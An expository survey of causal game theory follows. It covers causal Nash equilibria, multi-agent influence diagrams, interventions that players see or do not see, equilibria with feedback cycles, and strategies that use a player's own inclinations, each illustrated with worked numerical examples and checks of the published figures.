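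Halpern and Pass reply that the larger game would be very hard to write down. The response to a leak might itself leak, as might the response to that, and a strategy would have to cover this endless series. The rules would also have to specify the probability of each leak, and it is unclear what it means to intend an act that one may still revise. They can analyse the original game, which is finite, by using beliefs about what would happen if a player switched.

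This reply shows that their method is convenient, but the firms' cooperation in the larger game depends on each believing that the other also fears detection, right up to the moment when the decisions become final. The shorter description hides this. Suppose the firms had a last chance to revise their decisions undetected. Each firm would then sue regardless of what it had heard, because suing would gain it 1 at no risk. A firm that had planned to cooperate would be sued just like one that had planned to sue, so the fear of a leak would no longer deter anyone.

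Both firms normally know the chance of a leak if it is part of the rules. If it is instead part of each firm's beliefs, they can disagree about it, and one may put it at 10% and the other at 1%. With these payoffs, the firm that puts it at 1% would sue, since it would expect to gain 1 and lose only 0.2.

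## Games with a causal model of the environment

Players can know exactly what everyone will do and still be unsure what those actions would cause. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues designed their causal games for this kind of uncertainty. In these games, a single fixed causal model governs the environment. No player knows which model it is, and each has her own beliefs about it.

### The causal Nash equilibrium

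Each player first works out what every combination of acts is worth to her. As in the theorem for a single decision maker, she averages over the causal models she considers possible. Let a = (a₁, …, aₙ) be everyone's acts, and let pᵢ(g) be player i's degree of belief in model g. Her probability for an outcome c is then

Pᵢ(c | do(a)) = pᵢ(g₁)P₁(c | do(a)) + pᵢ(g₂)P₂(c | do(a)) + …

Weighting the outcomes by these probabilities gives the combination's expected utility for her, Uᵢ(a).

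A *causal Nash equilibrium* is a combination of acts from which no player can raise her own Uᵢ by changing only her own act.

The formula printed in 2019 differs from this one in two ways. It leaves out the sum over models, which must be a slip, because without it the outcome probabilities would not add up to 1. It also puts only the player's own act inside the do-operator and conditions on the others' acts as if she had merely observed them. But the other players are intervening too, so their acts belong inside the operator.

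For example, two neighbouring farmers each decide whether to spray against an insect. A good harvest is worth 1 and spraying costs 0.2. In model A, the insect damages crops, and each farmer has a 90% chance of a good harvest if both spray, but only 40% otherwise. In model B, the insect is harmless and the chance is 50% whatever they do. If both spray, a farmer who gives model A a probability of p expects 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) − 0.2. If only her neighbour sprays, she expects 0.4p + 0.5(1 − p). She should spray with her neighbour only if p is at least 0.4, so it is an equilibrium for both to spray if both farmers meet this condition. It is always an equilibrium for neither to spray, because a farmer who sprays alone pays 0.2 without improving her chance of a good harvest.

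The do-operator matters here if farmers have usually sprayed in years when they noticed more insects. In the records, a neighbour's spraying would then be correlated with poor harvests. A farmer who conditioned on her neighbour's act would count this correlation against spraying, even though spraying does no harm.

Once each farmer has calculated her Uᵢ, the farmers are playing an ordinary game with a payoff table. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes the 2019 construction as essentially a Bayesian game whose outcomes come from an unknown causal model. The possible models are the states, and what a player privately learns about them determines her type.

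Vonk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a version of the deterrence game. Its two possible causal structures differ in whether the attacker's decision can depend on the defender's capacity to retaliate. The attacker is certain which structure is right, while the defender considers them equally likely. Vonk and colleagues point out that in this example, uncertainty about the structure only changes the payoffs, though they expect complications when players hold more elaborate beliefs about each other's beliefs.

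The 2019 equilibrium therefore specifies how players fill in the payoff table, but doesn't change how they reason once they have it. A classical player with the right payoffs would act the same way.

### Influence diagrams with several players

Hammond and colleagues build the causal model into the game. They start from the *multi-agent influence diagram*, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed in the early 2000s. This is a Bayesian network with nodes for chance variables, decisions and utilities. Each decision and utility belongs to a player, and the arrows into a decision show what the player knows when she makes it. A *decision rule* gives the probability of each act given what she observes, and her *policy* is the set of rules for all her decisions. Once every player has a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network.

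Hammond and colleagues define a *causal game* as a diagram that becomes a *causal* Bayesian network whatever policies the players choose. In their games the players know the causal model, but the term has no settled meaning. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues use it for games whose players don't know the model, and Maiti and colleagues use it for a third kind of game, which involves the players' inclinations.

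Another of Vonk and colleagues' deterrence examples shows what the causal arrows add. The deterrer is strong or weak with equal probability and sends either an explicit threat or a vague one. In one equilibrium, it sends an explicit threat only when it is strong, and the adversary attacks only when the deterrer is weak. So when the deterrer sends an explicit threat, the adversary doesn't attack and the deterrer's payoff is 1. But if its allies force it to send an explicit threat regardless of its strength, it is weak half the time. In those cases the adversary attacks and the deterrer gets −1, so its average payoff is 0.

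### One example at three levels

Hammond and colleagues' main example is a worker who wants a job. She is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and she decides whether to go to university. The firm's hiring software has data on whether she went but not on her temperament. Getting the job raises her payoff by 5. Going to university lowers it by 1 if she is hard-working and by 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker and loses 2 by hiring a lazy one. It loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker and nothing by rejecting a lazy one. The firm should therefore hire whenever the chance that the applicant is hard-working is above one third.

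The game has three types of Nash equilibrium:

- *Nobody goes.* The firm hires applicants without degrees. It would hire a graduate with some probability q, which can be anything from 0 to 1 because no graduates apply.
- *Some go.* Half of hard workers go to university and no lazy ones do. The firm hires every graduate and 80% of the others.
- *Everyone goes.* The firm hires every graduate. It would hire someone without a degree at most 60% of the time.

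The table gives the worker's average payoff in each.

| | Nobody goes | Some go | Everyone goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without any intervention | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Prediction: she went to university | cannot happen | 4 | 3.5 |
| Intervention: someone sends her, and the firm doesn't know | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Counterfactual: she didn't go, but what if she had? | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.33 | cannot happen |

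In the middle equilibrium, the three questions have three different answers. All the workers who choose university are hard-working, so they get 5 − 1 = 4. A worker whom someone else sends is equally likely to be lazy, so university costs her 1.5 on average and she gets 3.5. Of those who stay away, only a third are hard-working. University would have cost them 1.67 on average, which would have left them with 3.33. (Hammond and colleagues print only −1.5 and 3.5 for the intervention and a single 3.5 for the counterfactual, but their payoffs and equilibria imply the values in the table.)

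### Before or after the players choose their policies

In the table, the firm keeps its hiring rule when someone sends the worker to university. Hammond and colleagues call such a change a *post-policy* intervention, because it comes after the players have settled on their policies. In a *pre-policy* intervention, the players know about the change and can adapt to it.

Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university. If the firm knows about the lottery, it knows that a degree is unrelated to temperament. Half of applicants are hard-working, so it hires everyone. The worker's average payoff is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. If the lottery is secret and the firm keeps its rule from the middle equilibrium, workers who win a place get 3.5 on average. The others get the job 80% of the time and average 4. The overall average is 3.75. Announcing the lottery therefore raises the worker's average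 payoff by 0.5, although the same people go to university.

"Before" and "after" refer to what the players know when they choose, not to the order of events. A regulator predicting the effect of a public rule usually needs the pre-policy answer, since companies will adapt to the rule.

To represent the difference, Hammond and colleagues add a second layer of nodes to the diagram. Each decision gets a node for its decision rule, and every other variable gets one for its probabilities or payoffs. Arrows into a decision-rule node show what the player takes into account when she chooses the rule. In the example, the worker's best rule depends on the firm's rule and the firm's depends on hers, so arrows run in both directions. But the worker has no use for the firm's payoffs once she knows its rule, so we can leave out the arrow from those payoffs to her rule. Hammond and colleagues give a test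 that identifies unnecessary arrows using only the diagram.

A pre-policy intervention changes a node in the second layer and affects the other players' rules through the arrows, while a post-policy intervention changes the decision itself and leaves all the rules unchanged.

Answering counterfactual questions requires two further assumptions, the first of which concerns players who randomise. The firm in the middle equilibrium hires 80% of applicants without degrees, but this doesn't determine whether it would have hired a particular rejected applicant in other circumstances. Hammond and colleagues assume that a player makes an independent random draw for every rule and every situation.

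The second assumption is about which policies the players would have had. After a post-policy change, they keep their actual policies. After a pre-policy change, we can either solve the whole game again, ignoring what the players actually did, or keep every rule that the change could not have affected. Hammond and colleagues mostly solve the game again because it is simpler, but they acknowledge that this can discard information.

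### Which equilibrium?

Whether the announced lottery is good for workers depends on which equilibrium the players would have been in without it. Workers end up with 4.25 under the lottery, which is better than 4 or 3.5 but worse than 5.

Hammond and colleagues therefore answer a causal question with a set of answers, one for each equilibrium that fits the evidence. We can then ask whether a claim holds in all of these equilibria or only in some. For instance, secretly sending workers to university does not raise their average payoff in any of the three equilibria, but lowers it only in the first two. We could also report the highest and lowest answers, or assign a probability to each equilibrium and average the answers.

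If we see even one worker at university, we can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody goes. If we learn that workers *always* go, only the last equilibrium remains. But we could not work out which equilibrium the players are in from the causal diagram, the payoffs and the share of hard workers alone. The worker has the same difficulty, because she needs to know how the firm treats graduates before she can decide whether to go to university.

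### Interventions that only some players see

Of Hammond and colleagues' two kinds of intervention, one is visible to every player and the other to none. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) let each player see a different set of interventions. For example, the worker may have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has a hiring quota that it hasn't disclosed to her.

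They prove that any intervention can be built from four basic operations: changing how a variable arises, changing a decision rule or set of probabilities, adding a variable, and removing one. Their method then puts these operations in an order such that each player sees the game as it stands at some stage. The steps at each stage are:

1. Find an equilibrium of the game as it stands.
2. Fix the policies of the players who will see no further changes.
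3. Apply the next set of changes and repeat.

One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Alice and Bob each serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves five years. Suppose the rule changes so that both go free if both cooperate, but only Alice knows this. In the game she sees, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Bob sees only the original game, so he defects. If Alice is equally likely to cooperate or defect, they serve an average of 4.5 years in total, compared with four in the original game, so the more lenient rule makes them worse off.

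This depends on Alice sometimes cooperating even though she gains nothing by it. Under the new rule, defecting leaves her just as well off as cooperating if Bob cooperates, and better off if he defects. A cautious Alice would always defect, and the total would stay at four years.

Commitment is a more robust example of why visibility matters. A leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right, with the leader's payoff first:

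| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Whatever the follower chooses, top gives the leader 1 more than bottom. The follower therefore expects top and chooses left, so the leader gets 2. But if she commits to bottom and the follower knows it, he chooses right and she gets 3. If she instead commits to tossing a coin between top and bottom, he still prefers right, and she gets 3.5 on average. Her best commitment is to choose top two thirds of the time. The follower is then indifferent, and if he chooses right, she gets about 3.67 on average.

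In Mishra and colleagues' terms, a commitment is an intervention on the leader's decision rule that the follower can see. If she commits to bottom in secret, the follower still chooses left and she gets only 1. (Their text gives 2, but 1 is the figure in their payoff table.)

Before she commits, the leader can be certain, correctly, that the follower will choose left. Once he can no longer react, this probability is all she needs to choose between top and bottom. To see that a public commitment would benefit her, she also needs to know how his rule depends on hers. Classical game theory has long accounted for this advantage by treating the commitment as a first move. The causal model represents public and secret commitments as the same change to the same diagram, differing only in which players see it.

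### Choices that depend on each other in a cycle

In these diagrams, the players' rules can depend on each other in a cycle, but their acts cannot. In some settings, though, the acts adjust to each other until they settle. In *Equilibrium Causal Games*, Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026) study what an observer can learn about such a system from its settled states.

Dadgostari and Nazemi's equilibrium causal game combines a game with a causal model that may contain cycles. It also specifies what an observer can measure and which equilibrium the players reach if there are several. An intervention can change how a variable is determined, a player's payoffs, who takes part, or the rule for selecting an equilibrium, and the system then settles into equilibrium again. Dadgostari and Nazemi require a unique equilibrium or a stated selection rule so that the model gives one answer instead of a set. The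 modeller therefore has to supply the information that Hammond and colleagues leave open.

One of their examples has two agents, whom we can think of as power companies choosing how much to produce:

- q₁ = θ₁ − ½q₂ + ε₁
- q₂ = θ₂ − ½q₁ + ε₂

Here q is a company's output, θ is known conditions such as its costs, and ε is an independent disturbance. Each company produces half a unit less for every extra unit its rival produces. Given the known conditions, the correlation between the two outputs would be −0.80. A modeller who drew arrows only from each company's conditions to its own output would wrongly expect the outputs to be unrelated once she knew those conditions.

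The effect of a change also depends on whether the feedback continues. If someone forces the first company to produce one more unit, its own equation no longer applies and the second company produces 0.5 units less. If θ₁ rises by 1 instead, both companies keep reacting to each other, and the first ends up producing 1.33 units more and the second 0.67 units less.

Adjustment for a common cause can still work when the outcome is part of a cycle. In another of Dadgostari and Nazemi's examples, a treatment directly raises an outcome by 1 unit. The outcome and a third variable then reinforce each other, and each trip around the loop adds 30% of what the previous one added. The total effect is 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. A common cause of treatment and outcome makes the effect look like 2.14 in the raw data, but adjusting for that cause recovers 1.43. The general condition for adjustment to work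 resembles the back-door criterion, with a definition of blocked paths that allows for cycles.

Sometimes no adjustment is enough. Dadgostari and Nazemi construct two systems with the same variances and covariances in which the same intervention has an effect of 0.50 or 0.20. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose two shops' prices vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.5. If each shop's price is a linear response to the other's plus an independent bell-curve disturbance, both of these models fit:

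- Shop 1 matches 50 cents of every dollar by which shop 2 raises its price, and shop 2 ignores shop 1.
- Shop 1 matches only 20 cents, and shop 2 matches 33 cents of every dollar by which shop 1 raises its price.

The data provide three numbers (two variances and a covariance), but the model has four unknowns (two responses and the sizes of two disturbances). If a price increase is profitable for shop 2 only when shop 1 matches at least 30 cents, shop 2 should raise its price under the first model but not under the second. More records of the same kind would not help it decide.

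Other information might show which model is right. Suppose a tax applies only to shop 2 and affects shop 1 only through shop 2's price. If the tax raises shop 2's price by a dollar and shop 1's by 50 cents, the first model is right. Disturbances that do not follow a bell curve can also narrow the possibilities, as can knowledge of the game. For example, if the shops respond to each other equally strongly and their prices settle down, each must match about 27 cents of a dollar change in the other's price. Dadgostari and Nazemi show that some symmetries between players' payoffs narrow the range of possible effects in this way, though only in certain cases to a single answer.

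The problem is harder if the observer sees the players' choices only through instruments that mix them together in an unknown way. Dadgostari and Nazemi work out how many targeted experiments the observer needs when the system is linear and she also doesn't know who influences whom. Under their conditions, she has to alter how each variable responds to the others, one variable at a time. She can skip one variable only if it directly influences all the rest.

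### What the models add to game trees, and what they cost

A tree is the usual way to represent a game with several moves. It shows who moves when, what they know and what everyone receives. It doesn't show how an intervention would change the game, though anyone who knows how a public intervention changes the tree can redraw it and solve the new game. For example, if a game involved the air pressure and a barometer, the tree could put the reading before the pressure, as long as each combination of the two had the right probability. Such a tree wouldn't show that forcing the needle down leaves the pressure unchanged. A causal game does show this, and it also separates the effect of an intervention that players know about from the effect of one that they don't.

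Influence diagrams show which variables are unrelated, so we can often find more parts of a game to solve separately than we could from the game tree. According to Hammond and colleagues, this makes equilibria faster to compute and rules out more threats that a player would have no reason to carry out.

The modeler has to supply the causal diagram, the probabilities of the chance variables and the players' utilities. She does not need probabilities for the decisions, because solving the game provides them. To answer counterfactual questions, she also needs the equations underlying the probabilities. If the players are unsure of the causal model, as in the 2019 construction, she needs a diagram for every model they consider possible, each player's beliefs about the models, and each player's beliefs about the others' beliefs. Vonk and colleagues warn that finding the equilibria may then be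 too complex in practice, and they say causal game theory still has limited practical applications.

Even deciding what counts as a chance variable can be difficult. Vonk and colleagues' deterrence example treats the deterrer's strength as a matter of chance, but a deterrer that can build up its forces partly decides its own strength. The modeller must also make an assumption about how the players choose. Hammond and colleagues usually assume that everyone knows the game's probabilities and payoffs and plays a best reply. If players forget what they once knew or did, there may be no equilibrium in which they randomise separately at each decision, which leaves the set of answers empty.

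Finally, the calculations grow quickly. Mishra and colleagues say their method, like most calculations with Bayesian networks, is intractable in general. It is practical only when there are few players, each with few acts, and the diagram is not too densely connected.

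## Strategies that use a player's own inclination

A gambler in the rigged casino did best by noticing which machine she was about to play and choosing the other one. Maiti and colleagues build a theory of games around players who can do this. Each player has an inclination, and hidden factors may influence both her inclination and the payoffs. She can deal with the inclination in several ways:

- follow it
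- ignore it and take a fixed act, or choose among fixed acts at random
- map each inclination to an act, for example by always doing the opposite.

With two acts there are four maps from inclination to act: follow the inclination, go against it, always take one act, or always take the other. With three acts there are 3³ = 27. Ordinary game theory covers only the fixed acts and random mixtures of them.

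### The causal Prisoner's Dilemma

The police question Ann and Bob separately about a crime. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by betraying the other. Their payoffs also depend on circumstances that neither can observe, such as the judge's temperament or the competence of their lawyers. Each player's circumstances are adverse with probability 0.6 and favourable with probability 0.4, independently of the other's. Maiti and colleagues' results imply these payoffs, with Ann's first:

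| | Adverse for both (36%) | Adverse for Ann only (24%) | Adverse for Bob only (24%) | Favourable for both (16%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | −1.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann cooperates, Bob defects | −14, 0 | −8, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |
| Ann defects, Bob cooperates | 0, −14 | 0, 0 | 0, −8 | −3, 0 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0, −8 | −8, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both players take fixed acts, we can average each row over the circumstances. The result is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma:

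| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann cooperates | −1.02, −1.02 | −6.96, −0.48 |
| Ann defects | −0.48, −6.96 | −1.92, −1.92 |

Defecting is better for Ann whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob, so in the only equilibrium both defect and get −1.92.

Suppose that both players sense their own circumstances without realising it. If they judge their circumstances well, each is inclined to cooperate when hers are favourable and to defect when they are adverse. If they judge badly, these inclinations are reversed. The ordinary game is the same in both cases, because a fixed act does not depend on the player's inclination.

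If both players judge well and follow their inclinations, each gets 0 in all four circumstances. If both judge badly and follow their inclinations, each averages −2.46 (Maiti and colleagues give −2.4), which is worse than the ordinary equilibrium. The next table gives Ann's average payoff for every pair of strategies when both judge badly. Bob's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Bob follows | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob goes against |
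| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann follows | −2.46 | −1.26 | −8.88 | −7.68 |
| Ann cooperates | −2.70 | −1.02 | −6.96 | −5.28 |
| Ann defects | 0 | −0.48 | −1.92 | −2.40 |
| Ann goes against | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0 | 0 |

Maiti and colleagues describe how two players might move through this table. Both start by following their inclinations. Ann then switches to reasoning about fixed acts, so she defects, which gives her 0 and Bob −8.88. Bob then defects too, and both get −1.92. The ordinary game-theoretic analysis ends there. But Bob can do better by going against his inclination, which gives him 0 and Ann −2.40. Once Ann also goes against hers, both get 0, and neither can gain by changing.

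The players could also reach this result by elimination. Defecting is always better than following or cooperating, and once both players rule those out, going against the inclination is always better than defecting. If they judge well instead, the same table applies with "follows" and "goes against" swapped, so both should follow their inclinations.

To choose between following her inclination and going against it, a player has to know how it relates to her circumstances. She can't learn this from the ordinary payoff table.

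### How general is the example?

Maiti and colleagues prove that for any ordinary game's payoff table, we can construct two causal models that both produce the table when players take fixed acts. Players who follow their inclinations do better than in the ordinary equilibrium in one model and worse in the other.

The proof adds a side bet to the game. Suppose a player has two acts, and a hidden fair coin determines which one she is inclined towards. She wins 10 if her act matches the coin and loses 10 if it doesn't. A fixed act matches half the time, so the bet is worth 0 on average and the payoff table stays the same. But if she follows her inclination, she wins 10 every time, or loses 10 every time if the bet is reversed. With large enough stakes, this gain or loss outweighs anything else in the game.

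The 2025 statement of the theorem compares *equilibrium* payoffs when players may either follow their inclinations or take fixed acts. The proof only compares the payoffs from following inclinations. A player who was free to take a fixed act would not keep following an inclination that lost her 10 each time.

Like the causal hierarchy theorem, the result shows that information about fixed acts leaves something undetermined. It doesn't show how often people's inclinations carry useful information, since the proof assumes an inclination that matches the coin.

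### Choosing how to reason

Another of Maiti and colleagues' games shows that having more options can hurt a player. She therefore shouldn't always consider every map, even though the maps include all her other strategies. In this game, Bob can follow his inclination or take one of two fixed acts. His two fixed acts have the same payoffs as each other, as do Ann's.

| | Bob follows | Bob takes a fixed act |
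| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann follows | −2, 2 | −2, −2 |
| Ann takes a fixed act | 0, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Ann goes against | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If Ann can't go against her inclination, a fixed act is best for her whatever Bob does. Bob then follows his inclination, and both get 0. If she can go against her inclination, doing so is best for her whatever Bob does. Bob expects this and takes a fixed act, so both get −1, and Ann is worse off for having the extra option.

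Maiti and colleagues therefore add a prior game, in which each player chooses one of four menus of strategies: "follow only", "fixed acts only", "follow or take a fixed act", and "all maps". The payoff for each combination of menus is what the players would get in a Nash equilibrium of the original game if they were limited to those menus. A player is *counterfactually rational* if she chooses both her menu and her strategy to maximise her expected payoff, given that the others do too.

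To solve the whole game, we:

1. find a Nash equilibrium of the prior game
2. let each player keep every menu that she chooses with positive probability, and discard the rest
3. find a Nash equilibrium of the original game with the remaining strategies.

Maiti and colleagues call the result a causal Nash equilibrium, but Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues use that name for a different equilibrium, so we can call this one a *menu equilibrium*. A menu equilibrium always exists, because Nash's theorem applies to both the prior game and the original game, which each have finitely many players and strategies. There may be several, and if a restricted game has more than one equilibrium, we also have to decide which one supplies the payoffs for the prior game.

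In the example, the prior game has an equilibrium in which Ann chooses "fixed acts only", Bob chooses "follow or take a fixed act", and both get 0. If Ann switched to "all maps", Bob would take a fixed act and she would get −1.

This works only if Bob knows which menu Ann has chosen. If she could secretly go against her inclination while Bob followed his, she would get 2. Her choice of menu is therefore a public commitment, like the leader's commitment to an act in the earlier leader-follower game. Maiti and colleagues suggest that a player can give up the maps by refusing to notice her inclination, but Bob would need some way to check that Ann had done this. They assume that the players' ability to discard options is common knowledge, and they accept that discarding an option is not always credible. For instance, if two players in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma had both given up defecting,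 each would want that option back.

The prior game also has a worse equilibrium, in which Ann chooses "all maps", Bob chooses "fixed acts only", and both get −1. We might rule it out because "fixed acts only" is never better for Bob than "follow or take a fixed act", but the definition of equilibrium requires only that neither player gains by switching alone.

Maiti and colleagues' dominance theorem applies only when the prior game has an equilibrium in which each player chooses one menu for certain. By the definition of an equilibrium, no player can then do better by switching to another menu while the others keep theirs. The abstract of *A Causal Approach to Game Theory*, the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, claims more broadly that these strategies "dominate strategies based on standard game theory". But the theorem does not imply that players end up better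 off than in the ordinary equilibrium.

They can end up worse off. Suppose each of two players has her own hidden coin and is inclined towards the act that matches it. If she matches, she gains 1 and the other player loses 3. If she doesn't, she loses 1 and the other player gains 3. Any fixed act matches half the time, so each player's expected payoff in the ordinary game is 0. But each player gains by following her inclination, whatever the other does, so both choose menus that allow it and each ends up with −2.

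### Inclinations as private types

A defender of classical game theory can answer that Harsanyi's Bayesian games already cover inclinations. Let each player's type be her inclination. Her payoff from a combination of acts a, when the players' inclinations are x′, is

uᵢ(a, x′) = E[Yᵢ | do(a), inclinations x′]

where Yᵢ is her reward. In a Bayesian game, a strategy assigns an act to each type, so the strategies are exactly Maiti and colleagues' maps.

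The reply works for the causal Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both players judge badly and Ann expects Bob to go against his inclination. He will then defect with probability 0.6, when his circumstances are adverse, and otherwise cooperate. Ann's expected payoffs are:

| Ann's type | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclined to cooperate (her circumstances are adverse) | 0.6 × (−14) + 0.4 × (−1) = −8.8 | 0 |
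| Inclined to defect (her circumstances are favourable) | 0 | 0.6 × (−8) + 0.4 × (−3) = −6 |

Both types of each player go against their inclination. The Bayesian equilibrium gives each player 0, so it reproduces the whole improvement over −1.92. In *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim use this equivalence in their algorithm and note that each stage of play "reduces to a Bayesian Game" in which a player's type is her inclination.

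Maiti and colleagues' games strictly generalise ordinary games, as they claim, only if ordinary games are described just by fixed acts and their average payoffs. A Bayesian game with the right types has the same strategies and equilibria as theirs, and even the choice of menus could be a public first move in a larger classical game.

Maiti and colleagues argue that inclinations nevertheless differ from the information that game theorists usually study. In one example, a couple chooses between the ballet and a football match. Going to the ballet together is worth 2 to her and 1 to him, going to football together is worth 1 to her and 2 to him, and going to different events is worth nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each picks their own favourite two thirds of the time and gets about 0.67 on average. (The paper prints 0.75.) Now suppose advertising sways them both, so that both are inclined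 towards the ballet half the time and both towards football the other half. If they follow their inclinations, each gets 1.5 on average, and neither gains by deviating.

Maiti and colleagues point out that a couple using a coin toss would first have to agree on what heads meant, whereas inclinations need no agreement. Aumann's correlated equilibrium needs no such agreement either, because each player directly receives a suggested act, chosen by chance. The inclinations in this example play the same role as those suggestions.

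A Bayesian game does leave out where its payoffs come from. To fill in uᵢ(a, x′), the players have to know what would happen if a player inclined to cooperate defected instead, which requires a causal model or, as in the casino, an experiment that records inclinations before assigning acts. The Bayesian game also assumes that each player knows her type, but a real player may never have noticed her inclination.

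Learning is harder still if the players can't see each other's inclinations. Maiti and colleagues offer a method for two players that uses the pattern of payoffs. Both players note their own inclinations and then act at random. Suppose they judge badly, Ann was inclined to cooperate, and both cooperated. Her payoff is −1.5 in 60% of such cases and −1 in the other 40%, so she can infer that Bob has two hidden types with those frequencies. She can then use the frequencies to recognise the same two types when the players act differently. She still doesn't know which type is inclined to cooperate, but she doesn't need to, because she considers every map from his types to his acts. After 100,000 rounds, the learned payoffs were within about 0.05 of the true ones. The method would fail if Bob's two types were equally common, because Ann could no longer match them by frequency.

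Whether an inclination is worth using also depends on how others respond to it. In another example, a police officer and an armed suspect decide simultaneously whether to shoot. One suspect in ten is a criminal. Maiti and colleagues assume that criminals shoot and civilians don't. The officer's average payoff is then −0.2 for never shooting, −0.11 for following an instinct that is right 90% of the time, and −0.99 for following one that is wrong 90% of the time. They conclude that a law against shooting would do harm if officers have good instincts. But given the example's payoffs, a criminal who knew that the officer would not shoot would also prefer not to shoot. The law would then bring the officer's average payoff to −0.1, slightly better than following the good instinct.

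### Longer games

*Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the theory to games with several moves. At each move, a player can use both what she has observed and her current inclination. For any fixed strategies of the other players, her best map is at least as good as her best strategy without inclinations, since she can ignore her inclinations. Menu equilibria still exist if the game is finite and the players remember what they knew and did. The dominance theorem carries over with the same condition.

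The causal description can also be much shorter than a game tree, and Maiti and Bareinboim prove that it is never more than a constant factor longer. If two players each choose between two acts for 20 rounds, the tree has 4²⁰ branches, or about a trillion, while a causal model can describe each round with the same few equations. Much of this reduction comes from describing the state of play instead of its whole history, which other classical models also do.

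Maiti and Bareinboim tested the theory on Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and there is a single round of betting. They added body language that influences the other player's inclination and signals the right card 80% of the time. One player used her inclinations, while the other followed the standard equilibrium strategy. When the two players took turns going first, the player who used her inclinations won on average.

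For example, suppose the equilibrium player bets and the other player holds the queen. In equilibrium, a player who opens with a bet holds the king three times as often as the jack. Calling costs 1 chip and can win the 3 in the pot, so it is worth 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, the same as folding. But if the player with the queen calls only when her opponent's body language suggests a jack, and this signal is right 80% of the time for either card, she gains 0.25 × 0.8 × 3 − 0.75 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.45 chips on average each time she faces such a bet. The standard strategy is an equilibrium only if the cards stay secret. Analyzing the hand as a Bayesian game that included the signal would also lead her to call only when it suggests a jack.

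Maiti and Bareinboim also repeat the causal Prisoner's Dilemma, drawing new circumstances each round. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for repeated dilemmas, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous act. These are the average payoffs per round, with Ann's first:

| Ann | Bob | Both judge well | Both judge badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | −1.0, −1.0 | −1.0, −1.0 |
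| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | −1.9, −1.9 | −1.9, −1.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | Follows his inclination | −3.56, −0.08 | −1.56, −4.28 |
| Always defects | Follows his inclination | −2.4, 0 | 0, −8.9 |

If Bob judges well and follows his inclination, tit-for-tat is worse for Ann than always defecting. It copies an act that suited Bob's circumstances in the previous round, and those circumstances are unrelated to the current ones. If Bob judges badly, he can get better results by going against his inclination.

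In their later paper, Maiti and Bareinboim had an agent learn this game without seeing its opponent's inclinations. Over 10,000 rounds, tit-for-tat lost about 35,000 and always defecting lost about 23,000, while the learning agent stayed near zero. They also prove that an agent can learn an approximate equilibrium if it sees the others' inclinations after each move. With two players and two acts each, the number of episodes that guarantees this is about 16 times the standard number. The paper assumes that the players' inclinations are independent once we know the state of the game, so it would not cover the couple swayed by the same adverts.

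### A negative result for leaders and followers

Thumm (2026), in *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, found no benefit from a similar extension in which a leader acts first, then a follower sees the act and responds. Both can follow their inclinations, take deliberate acts or use maps. Thumm compared the players' total payoff with that of the standard leader-follower equilibrium, in which the leader chooses an act by working out the follower's best reply to each one.

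Thumm tested 50 randomly generated games and 50 runs of games designed to favour inclinations, such as coordination games and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players are inclined to cooperate. The total payoff was the same as the standard one in all 100. Leaders chose to follow their inclinations 96% of the time, but acted as they would have if they had chosen deliberately. Telling the follower how the leader had chosen made no difference. A simulation of 240 government contracts also showed no savings.

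According to Thumm, working backwards from the follower's best reply removes any advantage, because good instincts select the act the leader would have chosen anyway and she ignores poor ones. Thumm concludes that equilibrium concepts based on best replies are "fundamentally incompatible" with advantages from causal reasoning.

The causal Prisoner's Dilemma is a counterexample to that conclusion. Suppose Ann moves first, Bob sees her act, and both judge badly. With fixed acts, Bob defects whatever Ann does, so Ann defects too and both get −1.92. If both can use maps, Ann can go against her inclination. Bob's best reply is then to go against his own, whichever act he sees. Both get 0, the highest payoff in the game, so Ann has no reason to change. The players work backwards from best replies, as Thumm's do, yet their total payoff rises by 3.84.

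The gain is possible because a player can learn from her inclination about circumstances that affect the payoffs. Thumm's explanation assumes instead that one act is best for the leader whatever the circumstances. In the Prisoner's Dilemma in the paper's appendix, for example, a hidden number determines whether the leader is inclined to cooperate, but the payoffs are those of a standard dilemma, so her inclination is no more informative than the toss of a weighted coin.

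An inclination that carries no information about payoffs can still help players coordinate, but it adds nothing if one player moves first and the other sees the move. The couple who both followed the adverts got 3 between them, compared with about 1.33 in the symmetric equilibrium. If she buys her ticket first and he sees it, they both go to the ballet, and their payoffs of 2 and 1 also add up to 3. Thumm's coordination games are similar. In one, the players could meet at an outcome worth 30, 20 or 10 in total, and a player who moves first chooses the best of these without help from instinct.

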